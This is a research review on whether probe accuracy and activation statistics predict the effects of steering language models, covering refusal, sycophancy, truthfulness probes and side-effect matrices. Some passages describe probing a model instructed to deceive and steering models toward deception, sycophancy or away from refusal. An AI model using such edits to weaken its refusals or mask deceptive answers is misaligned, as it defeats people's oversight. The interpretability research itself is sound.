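The probe separated the headings perfectly, but steering with it left about five times as many tool calls as steering with the difference of means. Among the three directions that carry information about the heading, those that separated the headings better had less control over tool use. The probe still reduced tool use more than the random direction did. In the main experiment, the unsteered model averaged 3.53 calls on math problems. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that steering in almost any direction reduces tool use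 somewhat.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates. Between reasoning and code headings, the first coordinate differs by 4 on average but varies a lot, with a standard deviation of 4. The second differs by only 0.5 but hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A classifier that wants to avoid mistakes will rely on the second coordinate. The standard formula for such a classifier, linear discriminant analysis, divides each difference by its variance:

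$$w = \left(\frac{4}{4^2},\ \frac{0.5}{0.1^2}\right) = (0.25,\ 50)$$

This direction separates the headings almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999, while the difference of means, (4, 0.5), has an AUROC of about 0.76. When both are scaled to the same length and used to steer, the difference of means moves the first coordinate by 4, while the classifier's direction moves it by only 0.02 and moves the second coordinate by eight times its natural difference. If the rest of the network depends on the first coordinate, steering with the better classifier will have almost no effect.

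Probe accuracy is also an unreliable guide for choosing a layer. In *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026) studied three speech recognition models that make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others. They trained probes at every layer to detect attributes like age and accent, then steered recordings from a group with more errors toward a group with fewer. For sex in the Whisper model, the rank correlation between a layer's probe accuracy and the benefit of steering there was 0.004. Probe accuracy was highest at layer 9, while steering helped most at layer 23. For age in HuBERT, another of the models, the correlation was 0.643, and the best layers were 13 for probing and 12 for steering. The researchers could not have predicted from the probe results whether the correlation would be high or low.

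The same experiments show that an edit can change a probe's classifications as intended without making transcription much more accurate. In the third model, Wav2Vec2, steering raised the share of male speakers whom the next layer's probe classified as female from 8% to 99.87%, but the word error rate rose from 36.76% to 36.88%. The shift had disappeared by the final layer, where about 40% were classified as female with or without steering. In one test with Whisper, a similar shift lasted to the end of the encoder, but the error rate fell by only 0.24 percentage points. Across 22 follow-up tests of promising or informative settings, the largest reduction was under 0.7 points.

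### Features a probe shares with the model

A probe's direction combines many features, and the model may use only some of them. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) separated the features the model uses from those it doesn't. They studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with an AUROC of 0.98. The model had to answer "True" or "False" under an instruction to deceive.

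A sparse autoencoder, with feature directions $d_i$ and strengths $f_i$, let them split up the probe's output:

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely $d_i$ aligns with the probe, then ranked them again by the gradient of the model's answer, measured as the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Only 12 of the top 100 features on one list were also in the top 100 of the other, though chance alone would give fewer than one.

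When Tiwari and colleagues ablated features from the top of both lists, the model's answer flipped on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Ablating the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6% of answers, and ablating random features flipped 1%, so the probe-only features have a weak effect. The gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower when they ranked features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. In that test, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

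Neither ranking accounts for how active a feature is. A feature may be closely aligned with the probe but almost always off, and removing a feature that is off changes nothing. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's output, which includes how strongly they activate, ablating them flipped 17.6% of answers. Ablating the 16 most closely aligned features flipped 6.1%, and ablating the 16 with the largest gradients flipped 5.4%. Attribution patching avoids part of this problem because it multiplies the gradient by the size of the change, which is the feature's full activation when the feature is ablated.

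Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so this probe had found something that the model uses. Ablating the shared features made the model say "False" more often without making it more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only four changed the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. A developer who predicted only that the edit would affect answers about truth would have been right, but would not have known that the model would say "False" more often or become less accurate.

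### How accurate does a direction have to be?

Readability may predict control, but only above some level. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) offer some evidence for this in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*. They asked models factual questions, told them that their correct answers seemed wrong, and recorded whether they switched to a wrong answer. For each question that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation when the model held firm from the average when it gave in. They then averaged these differences across questions to get a direction, and scored each question with a direction computed from all the others. Before collecting data, they decided to count a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70.

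They then ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models and measured how often answers flipped on held-out questions:

| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in flips (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Ablation had a detectable effect only for the direction that was well above the threshold, cutting flips from 17.8% to 13.0%. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a direction's margin above the threshold predicts whether ablating it will have an effect.

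Three models are limited evidence for this conclusion. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes a fall of 4.8 points, so ablating its direction may have had the same effect as in Qwen2.5-7B. The result for Llama-3.1-8B rules out a fall that large, but with the software used for the ablation, the model got stuck repeating itself in 13% of conversations, both with and without the edit. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, had an AUROC of 0.720. Aamir and Bin Adil predict that ablating its direction would have no effect, but they didn't run the test because of a spending limit set in advance.

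The evidence is stronger for a narrower claim, that statistical significance shows that activations along a direction carry information about the outcome, but not that the model uses that information. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly outperformed directions fitted to shuffled labels, the usual test of significance, and a researcher could have reported it as a discovery on that basis. Even in the successful case, ablation removed only about a quarter of the flips.

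### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

The direction may also come from the wrong point in a response. Steering vectors are usually computed by comparing finished responses that show a behavior with finished responses that don't. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* distinguishes detection features, which respond to behavior already in the text, from prediction features, which indicate what the model is likely to do later.

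To train a probe on future behavior, the researchers needed to know how likely each behavior was at each point in a response. They sampled ten responses per prompt from four reasoning models, cut each response after every sentence, and generated ten new continuations from every cut. If three of the ten showed the behavior, the label at that point was 0.3. Small differences in wording could greatly change how likely a behavior was. In one example, a response that began "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance 70% of the time, compared with 40% for one that began "Alright, so I need to".

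They trained linear probes to predict these labels from the activation at the end of each sentence. Across six behaviors, the probes predicted whether a behavior was more likely than not with 64% to 91% accuracy. These percentages are hard to interpret on their own because some behaviors had one outcome that was much more common than the other. One model gave wealth-seeking answers only 8% of the time, so always guessing "no" would usually have been right. The errors in the predicted probabilities are more informative, averaging about 0.1 to 0.2 for open-ended behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy, and 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice questions. In every case, the probes did much better than always predicting the average.

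The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on final answers only. It did much worse than the earlier probe during the reasoning, gradually caught up as the response neared its end, and did equally well on final answers. This is probably because a finished refusal contains the words of a refusal, so a probe can classify every training example correctly by recognizing those words. Halfway through the reasoning, those words may not have appeared yet, or the model may be discussing a refusal that it won't go on to make. Other features indicate whether the response will end in a refusal, but the probe could fit its training data without learning them.

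This may be part of the reason that steering vectors built from finished text often damage a model's output. However, the paper doesn't test whether adding a prediction direction to the activations would do any better. Its steering method samples several candidates for the next sentence and keeps the one with the best score from a future-behavior probe, without changing the activations. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, this lowered the rate of sycophantic answers from 70% to 14% or raised it to 94%, depending on which candidates it kept. These results show that the probe can be used to choose between pieces of text, but not what would happen if someone removed or amplified the features it relies on.

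### Features with a causal role

The evidence so far is mostly about readable features that are poor places to edit. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) instead started from features with a known causal role and asked whether they were better at predicting if Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

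The John-and-Mary task illustrates their best method, counterfactual simulation. Earlier research had found that models solve this task by working out whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. Huang and colleagues located the part of the residual stream that holds this position. To predict whether the model answered a new prompt correctly, they copied that prompt's position signal into the model's runs on several other prompts it had answered correctly. If the signal encodes "second" and the model then names the second person in those prompts, the signal is intact and the original answer is probably right. If the outputs are inconsistent, the model is probably not using its normal method, and the original answer is suspect.

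When the prompts used names from another language, counterfactual simulation separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997. A probe on the last token of the prompt scored 0.607, and the model's own confidence scored at most 0.767. In another task, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell between two bounds. On familiar prompts, the probe scored 0.955 and counterfactual simulation scored 0.907. When the prompts used a different currency format, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of ten such changes.

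The probe probably failed because many features correlate with correct answers on familiar prompts, but only a few help produce them. Changing the format can break the coincidental correlations while leaving the causal ones in place. The same should apply to edits, since an edit also puts the model in conditions absent from the probe's training data. But Huang and colleagues changed only the prompts, not the model, so this is an extrapolation.

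The method also requires someone to already know how the model solves the task, which is realistic for small puzzles but not for something like sycophancy. On familiar prompts that tested general knowledge across many subjects, where the known mechanism was very incomplete, the method did no better than the model's confidence. Even representations that strongly affect the answer can be poor predictors of whether it will be correct. This was true of some representations in early layers, probably because the model computes them properly whether or not it makes a mistake later.

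### What a probe has to show

A probe's reading can count as evidence about an edit only if it still tracks behavior when similar prompts are compared. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes paper gains and losses from settled ones, a difference that affects how much risk people take. The direction worked on new prompts, and a reading one standard deviation higher went with a bet about 84 Swiss francs larger, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. This link came from differences between the types of prompt. When Walsh and Barkett controlled for prompt type, the difference in bets fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. The change in the reading was also almost unrelated to the change in the bet (a correlation of 0.07) between matched prompts that differed only in whether the outcome was settled.

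The next requirement is to intervene on the model, with controls. Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all, which was important in the tool-use experiment. Reversing the sign is another easy check, since a direction that controls a behavior should push it one way when added and the other way when subtracted. In Walsh and Barkett's experiment, the average bet rose by 7 francs when they added their direction and by 12 when they subtracted it at the same strength. The median bet didn't change in either case, so the small increases in the average weren't evidence that the direction controlled betting.

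A failed intervention needs checking too, because the grader may be unable to detect the change. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) steered three models along directions for two kinds of empathy: sharing a person's feelings and understanding their situation. Steering toward shared feelings raised one model's score by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2, about a quarter of the natural gap between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts. Steering toward understanding produced no measurable change. But the grader couldn't reliably tell apart the replies in 16 pairs that Jisun had written to differ in understanding but not in warmth. Jisun therefore calls the effect unmeasurable instead of reporting no effect.

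Passing all of these checks shows that one direction affects one behavior in one model. To forecast edits, the probe's score also has to predict which of several edits will work, and how well, before anyone tries them. Bourrel and colleagues came closest to testing this when they compared layers, and they report rank correlations from −0.29 to 0.64. The checks also take a lot of work, since most of them involve making an edit and grading the results, so a probe saves work only if a relationship measured on some edits holds for others. Billa's logit-lens test is meant to generalize in this way for steering vectors.

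## Can one tell in advance whether a steering vector will work?

Steering vectors are quick to build, but developers have to find a layer and strength that work by trial and error, and the best choice differs between behaviors. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal et al., 2026) tried 22 layers at five strengths, or 110 rounds of steering and grading for each behavior in each model. Some behaviors barely respond at any setting. Ideally, an advance indicator would show whether a behavior can be steered and at which layer.

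### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Billa proposes three measurements for each layer, which together form the Linear Accessibility Profile. They apply to concepts that come with a set of prompts $x_i$, each with a correct one-token answer $t_i$. For example, the prompt "Paris is the capital of" has the answer "France".

The main measurement is logit-lens accuracy, the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the right answer first:

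$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\arg\max_v \text{LogitLens}(h_\ell^{(i)})_v = t_i\right]$$

The next is the probe gap. Billa trains a small network $f_\theta$ to correct the activation before the lens reads it, replacing $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + f_\theta(h_\ell)$. If $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is the accuracy after this correction, the gap is

$$\Delta(\ell) = A_{\text{mlp}}(\ell) - A_{\text{lin}}(\ell)$$

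A large gap suggests that the layer holds the answer in a form that the output matrix can't read. The last measurement is sensitivity to small random changes,

$$\lambda(\ell) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\lVert f(h_\ell + r\,\epsilon_k) - f(h_\ell)\rVert}{r}$$

where $f$ runs the rest of the model from layer $\ell$ to the logits, each $\epsilon_k$ is a random direction of length one, $r$ is 1% of the activation's length, and $K$ is 10. If $\lambda$ is high, later layers amplify any disturbance, so the effect of steering is hard to predict.

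The two accuracies give three regimes:

| State of the concept at a layer | $A_{\text{mlp}}$ | $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Low | Low | No steering method works |
| Present but not aligned with the output | High | Low | A difference of means fails, but a nonlinear method might work |
| Aligned with the output | High | High | A difference of means works |

As a rule of thumb, Billa advises against steering if $A_{\text{lin}}$ stays below 0.05 at every layer and considers steering promising if it peaks above 0.1.

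The prediction for absent concepts is probably too strong, since Hase and colleagues could insert new facts at layers where tracing found little sign of the old ones. $A_{\text{mlp}}$ is also hard to interpret. With 2.4 million parameters and a few hundred training prompts per concept, the correcting network may compute some answers itself instead of extracting them from the activation. On Gemma-2-2B, $A_{\text{mlp}}$ exceeded 0.9 by layer 5 for sequences such as days of the week, while $A_{\text{lin}}$ stayed at zero until layer 18.

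### Projecting the vector through the output matrix

Billa's explanation for why $A_{\text{lin}}$ should predict steering starts from the model's last step. Write $C$ for the final normalization followed by the output matrix. If $C$ is roughly linear, then adding a steering vector $d$ gives

$$C(h_\ell + d) \approx C(h_\ell) + C(d)$$

so the vector works when $C(d)$ favors the target token. Suppose the logits are 14 for "London" and 10 for "Paris", so that "Paris" has a probability of 1.8% between the two. A vector whose projection adds 3 to "Paris" and subtracts 3 from "London" raises this to 88%. A vector of the same length that adds 3 to both leaves it at 1.8%.

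The projection can reveal failures that $A_{\text{lin}}$ misses. On Gemma-2-2B, projecting the vector for Europe versus Asia ranked its target token third in the vocabulary, and steering worked. For odd versus even numbers, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was a respectable 0.27, but the target token ranked below 13,000th and steering had almost no effect.

However, the argument treats layer $\ell$ as the last one, so, like direct logit attribution, it ignores how later layers respond to the change. The projection also predicted steering less well than $A_{\text{lin}}$ did, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 across three models, against 0.86 to 0.90. If the projection is the mechanism, it would be expected to predict better, because $A_{\text{lin}}$ is computed without the steering vector. Billa suggests that $A_{\text{lin}}$ captures how the whole concept is organized in the output space. It may also reflect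 the model's ordinary accuracy. On prompts that Gemma-2-2B got wrong, $A_{\text{lin}}$ was at most 0.17, and in two non-transformer models, its peak nearly equaled ordinary accuracy for most concepts. Ordinary accuracy is therefore an obvious baseline to compare with $A_{\text{lin}}$ as a predictor of steering.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoder features steer much better when their top logit-lens tokens match their effect on the generated text. Features whose top tokens only match the text that activates them are relatively ineffective, even if they look relevant. But finding out what a feature does to the output requires changing it and running the model, so this method tests the edit in a way that takes little compute rather than predicting its effect in advance.

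### How well does the profile predict steering?

To test the profile, Billa picked a target answer for each concept and computed the difference in mean activations between prompts with that answer and prompts with other answers. Billa then added this difference to the activations on the other prompts and measured success by $\Delta P$, the rise in the target token's probability.

The main test used 24 closely matched families of prompts, each with two possible answers, such as metal or wood. Every family had about 22 items per answer and the same number of templates. Billa compared each family's peak $A_{\text{lin}}$ with its largest $\Delta P$. The table gives Spearman correlations, with the number of families in parentheses.

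| Model | All matched families | Only those with a peak above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.84 (14) |

Many families had an $A_{\text{lin}}$ near zero and didn't steer, which raises the correlations in the middle column. Without them, the profile still ranked concepts well on three models but only moderately on the other two. The profile is more reliable for ruling concepts out than for comparing the rest.

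The result also depends on using matched families. Across five more varied families (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word changes and analogies), Billa found a correlation of only 0.18, which was not significant (p = 0.54). Billa attributes the weak correlation to differences in the number of possible answers and the format of the prompts. Five families are too few to rule out a real relationship, and two of the steering vectors were based on only three or four target prompts. Still, the concepts a developer wants to compare will usually be more like the varied families than the matched ones.

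$A_{\text{lin}}$ measured on Qwen-1.5B predicted steering on Llama-8B with a correlation of 0.85, so a developer could screen concepts on a small model first. This suggests that much of what $A_{\text{lin}}$ measures is how easy a concept is for language models in general, rather than something particular to the model the developer plans to edit.

### Choosing the layer

Billa used the five varied families to test whether $A_{\text{lin}}$ can pick a layer. Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, $A_{\text{lin}}$ correlated with $\Delta P$ at 0.72 to 0.87 within each family and 0.78 overall. But both quantities rise with depth, so late layers tend to score high on both. After controlling for depth, the overall correlation was 0.51, and the correlation for geography was no longer significant. The 0.78 is a rank correlation and the 0.51 a linear one, so depth may not account for the whole drop.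 In three of the five families, sensitivity correlated more strongly with $\Delta P$ than $A_{\text{lin}}$ did, reaching −0.99 for arithmetic.

Steering at the layer with the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ achieved at least 99.7% of the best possible effect in four of the five families. In geography, the highest value was at the final layer, and steering there achieved only 0.1%. When Billa excluded the final layer, where the lens is often unreliable, the method came within 1% of the best effect in all five families, though always choosing the second-to-last layer would have achieved 79% to 100%. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had almost no effect. The accuracy of a trained probe was also a poor guide to which layer to choose, since it was over 93% at every layer.

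The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, is more accurate but was worse at finding the best layer to steer. It succeeded only for geography. On arithmetic, steering at the layer it indicated slightly lowered the target's probability. Billa's explanation is that the model applies its own output matrix to a steering vector, without the learned correction.

In one demonstration, Billa examined generated text rather than just token probabilities. Billa built a vector from prompts whose answer is "Paris" and prompts whose answer is "London", and added it to the model's activations on the London prompts. With the vector added at layer 22, Gemma-2-2B continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at the middle layer didn't change the text.

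### Behaviors without a one-word answer

$A_{\text{lin}}$ and $\Delta P$ are closely related, since both depend on how the output matrix scores a single token. A high correlation between them is useful, but predicting $\Delta P$ is much easier than predicting whether a model will become more sycophantic over a page of text, because sycophancy has no correct next token for the lens to measure.

Results for refusal differ from those for facts. In a test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Billa measured how well the refusal direction separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones, instead of using $A_{\text{lin}}$. This separability was 0.988 at the middle layer, where steering worked, and its correlation with the effect of steering was 0.945 across the layers tested. Steering at the middle layer had failed for facts, and class separation had been useless there when measured with a trained probe,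 but for refusal the middle layer worked and class separation was informative. One possible reason is that later layers turn an internal signal for refusal into suitable words, so the signal doesn't need to resemble any word.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, applied the profile to a harder case, medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong because of its own reasoning. None of 29 ways of steering with fixed vectors reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions. Liu attributed the failure to a concept that is present but not aligned with the output. As evidence, Liu reported that projecting the direction through the output matrix gave unrelated tokens such as "Knight", and that a small nonlinear network that edited the same layer raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, correcting 140 answers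 and spoiling 104. The case is compatible with the three regimes but is a weak test of them, because Liu replaced both of Billa's accuracy measures and used the new ones to explain steering failures, not to forecast them.

### Agreement and separation in the training examples

Other indicators don't need a target token. They use the activations that went into the steering vector, so they cost almost nothing extra.

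In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) steered two models on 40 multiple-choice datasets and measured the logit of the answer showing the behavior minus the logit of the other answer. They defined steerability as the slope of this difference as steering strength increases. On several datasets, the vector shifted the difference in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. Some vectors also worked better when the desired answer was option A, and others when it was B, although the training examples were balanced. Steerability in the two models had a correlation of 0.77, which suggests that it depends mostly on the dataset.

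Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the relevant property of the dataset. Each training example gives a pair of activations, $a_i^+$ with the behavior and $a_i^-$ without it, and the steering vector $v$ is the average difference. One indicator is how closely the individual differences agree with that average:

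$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\!\left(v,\ a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

The other is the discriminability index $d'$. Project every activation onto the line along $v$, and compare the distance between the two group averages with the spread within each group:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\,(s_+^2 + s_-^2)}}$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's projections. If both groups follow bell curves, a $d'$ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, a $d'$ of 2 to 0.92, and a $d'$ of 5 to more than 0.999. So $d'$ can still distinguish between datasets whose AUROCs are all close to 1. It also measures separation along the steering vector itself, whereas the probes whose accuracy failed to predict steering could use any direction that separates the groups.

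Across 36 datasets on Llama-2-7B, higher agreement and higher $d'$ were both associated with larger effects and fewer questions moving the wrong way. Between 3% and 50% of questions moved the wrong way, depending on the dataset. If the differences point in many directions, their average may not represent the behavior well for any one question.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best indicator was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of $v$ divided by the total variance within the two groups. Its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model, and 0.74 overall after controlling for either layer or dataset. Part of this correlation may arise because a longer vector has both a larger effect at the same strength and a higher ratio. But agreement,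 which doesn't depend on the vector's length, correlated with steerability nearly as well (0.63 to 0.82). In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the average recovered that direction (0.91).

### From multiple choice to open-ended text

These studies all measured steering on multiple-choice questions, but steering can affect multiple-choice answers and free text differently. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published steering vectors on both. The refusal vector greatly increased refusal on multiple-choice questions but not in generated answers. The sycophancy vector clearly increased sycophancy in generated answers but not on multiple-choice questions. In *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score of generated text, from 1.86 to about 2.08. An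 indicator that perfectly predicts multiple-choice results could therefore still mislead a developer who cares about what the model writes.

In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviors and used GPT-4.1 to grade its free-text answers. The separation between the positive and negative examples for a behavior did not correlate significantly with how strongly the steered answers showed it (r = −0.045, p = 0.76). This seems to contradict the multiple-choice results, but separation was measured differently. The paper describes it in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in graded trait scores. Unlike $d'$, neither version accounts for the spread within each group. Bas and Novak also steered every behavior at layer 15, so some may have failed only because that was the wrong layer.

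The type of behavior was a better guide to whether steering would work. Steering scored 90.8 out of 100 on personality traits, against 87.9 for prompting the same model to show them, and 71.3 against 69.4 on misaligned behaviors such as deception. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the details of Marie Curie's life. A developer can apply this rule without measuring anything. Steered output was less coherent, however, averaging 49.3 for coherence across all the behaviors, against about 88 with prompting.

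Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that many apparent steering failures occur because researchers haven't found the right layer and strength. They studied 20 open-ended concepts on three models of up to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they measured how well the training differences agreed at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the average number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2. This restriction noticeably worsened the result in eight of the 60 model-concept pairs, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

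They also propose an indicator of how well a concept can be steered at all, which they call granularity:

$$G = \frac{\text{average similarity of differences for the same question}}{\text{average similarity of all differences}}$$

If differences for the same question have a similarity of 0.6, but the average similarity over all pairs is 0.3, then the granularity $G$ is 2. In this case, the concept has a fairly clear direction for each question, but that direction changes between questions, so one fixed vector has to be a compromise. Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering result, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that result.

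Hundia and colleagues tested whether $d'$ could identify the best layer to steer in free text, for five behaviors and three models. When they built the vector by averaging over the tokens of a response, steering at the layer with the highest $d'$ achieved a median of 89% of the best layer's improvement. Trying the top three layers and keeping the best achieved 100%, with 15 rounds of grading instead of 110. When they built the vector from the last token only, the single top layer achieved 33%. They did not compare these results with a random or fixed choice of layer, so the high figures may partly mean that many layers work. The activations were much less informative about individual answers. In multiple choice, for three of the five behaviors, an answer's position along the steering direction showed almost perfectly whether steering had succeeded, but in free text this was inconsistent.

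The strength needed may also be partly predictable. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered with individual sparse-autoencoder features and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features with many similar directions nearby in the autoencoder's dictionary needed less strength, presumably because pushing along one also pushes along its neighbors. The rank correlation between this density and the strength needed was −0.55 at best, on Gemma-2-9B, and about −0.2 on Llama-3.1-8B, and density couldn't predict the actual strength required. On Llama, all 300 features tested raised refusals by ten points at some strength, so for these features only the required strength was left to predict.

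## Can the side effects of steering be forecast?

A steering vector that has its intended effect usually has other effects too. When Ong and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, toward explaining its policies more clearly, it also made far more unsolicited suggestions. They wanted to predict such changes before steering, but first had to measure enough of them to test their predictions.

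### Measuring the side effects

The study covered 67 behaviors, from asking clarifying questions to refusing risky requests, and used a difference-of-means vector for each one in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. A vector passed validation if steering with it reliably changed the intended behavior, and 52 vectors passed in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The study kept the remaining behaviors as targets, since steering toward another behavior could still affect them.

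A behavior can only change where it has an occasion to appear. The prompts therefore came from six sets of 16: ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", coding problems, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing, and requests that border on harmful. For each vector, the procedure was as follows:

1. Find the widest range of strengths, from steering away to steering toward, over which the text doesn't degenerate.
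2. At five evenly spaced strengths in that range, sample four answers to each of the 96 prompts.
3. Have a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and each target behavior, fit a straight line to the 20 scores and record its slope.
5. Average the slopes over the prompts.

With 67 vectors, that makes roughly 128,000 answers per model. If $s_{jp}$ is the score for behavior $j$ on prompt $p$ and $\alpha$ is the strength, the slope and its average are

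$$\hat\beta_{ijp} = \frac{\sum (\alpha-\bar\alpha)\,s_{jp}}{\sum (\alpha-\bar\alpha)^2}, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{1}{96}\sum_p \hat\beta_{ijp}$$

where the first two sums run over the 20 answers. The table of all the $M_{ij}$ is the *cross-effect matrix*, with a row for each steered behavior $i$ and a column for each measured behavior $j$. Multiplying an entry by the width of the strength range gives the total change in score across that range. If the average score rises steadily from 2.0 at one end to 2.4 at the other, the effect is 0.4.

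Ong and colleagues divided each average slope by its standard error, $\hat\sigma_{ij}/\sqrt{96}$, to separate real effects from noise. Here $\hat\sigma_{ij}$ is the spread of the slopes across prompts. For example, an effect of 0.25 with a spread of 0.8 gives a ratio of about 3.1. Each model had over 3,000 entries to test, so a plain 5% threshold would have produced more than 150 false positives even if steering had no side effects. So they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false positives among the reported effects below 5%.

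Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed, depending on the model, which is roughly 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the strongest exceeded a full point. In a small control experiment, steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007. The matrices were fairly reproducible. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt them from each half of the prompts, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86.

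These results all depend on the judge model's scores. A second judge model from another family ranked answers almost identically (0.93), but agreement with a human rater was weaker. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, and agreement reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four of the behaviors. The matrices are therefore reliable as a record of how judge models score answers, but it is less certain that human readers would see the same effects.

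### One large pattern

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Mathematically, this means that one number per steered behavior, multiplied by one number per target, reproduces most of the table:

$$M_{ij} \approx a_i\,b_j$$

The side effects follow a trade-off between elaboration and terseness. Steering toward many different behaviors made the model take more initiative, give more examples and build up explanations from the basics, while its answers became less punchy and less minimal. Steering toward other behaviors had the opposite effects.

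Most of the pattern in the side effects seems to come from steering, not from the judge giving longer answers higher scores. The largest pattern in the scores of unsteered answers explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, and a model of the side effects based on answer length explained at most 19%.

The pattern is less helpful for predicting particular side effects than one would expect from the 64%. Roughly half of the significant effects were mostly unrelated to it. On the two Gemma models, it accounted for less than half of the total squared effect on four core safety behaviors, compared with 60% on Qwen2.5-7B. Someone who knew only that a vector makes answers more elaborate would predict much of the overall change but could easily miss a change in refusals.

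### Why comparing steering vectors fails

One simple way to try to forecast a side effect is to compare the steering vectors for two behaviors, usually by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If the vectors for behaviors A and B point in similar directions, one would expect steering toward A to increase B.

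Steering a model toward one trait can increase a second trait even when steering toward the second decreases the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among the pairs where both effects were significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Stricter tests of these pairs confirmed 39 out of 39 on Gemma-3-4B, 89 out of 90 on Gemma-3-12B and 46 out of 53 on Qwen2.5-7B.

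No symmetric measure of similarity can be right about such a pair. By definition,

$$f(v_A, v_B) = f(v_B, v_A)$$

so the measure gives one prediction for two effects with opposite signs, and one of the two has to be wrong. This applies to cosine similarity and to any more sophisticated formula with the same property. If the effects are +0.3 and −0.3, the symmetric prediction with the smallest squared error is zero for both.

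Symmetry alone doesn't explain why cosine similarity predicted side effects so poorly. If 18% to 26% of the pairs with two significant effects have opposite signs, an ideal symmetric measure could still get 87% to 91% of the signs in those pairs right. Ong and colleagues fitted a line to predict side effects from cosine similarity, leaving out one behavior at a time and predicting its effects. The line explained 6% of the held-out variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen2.5-7B.

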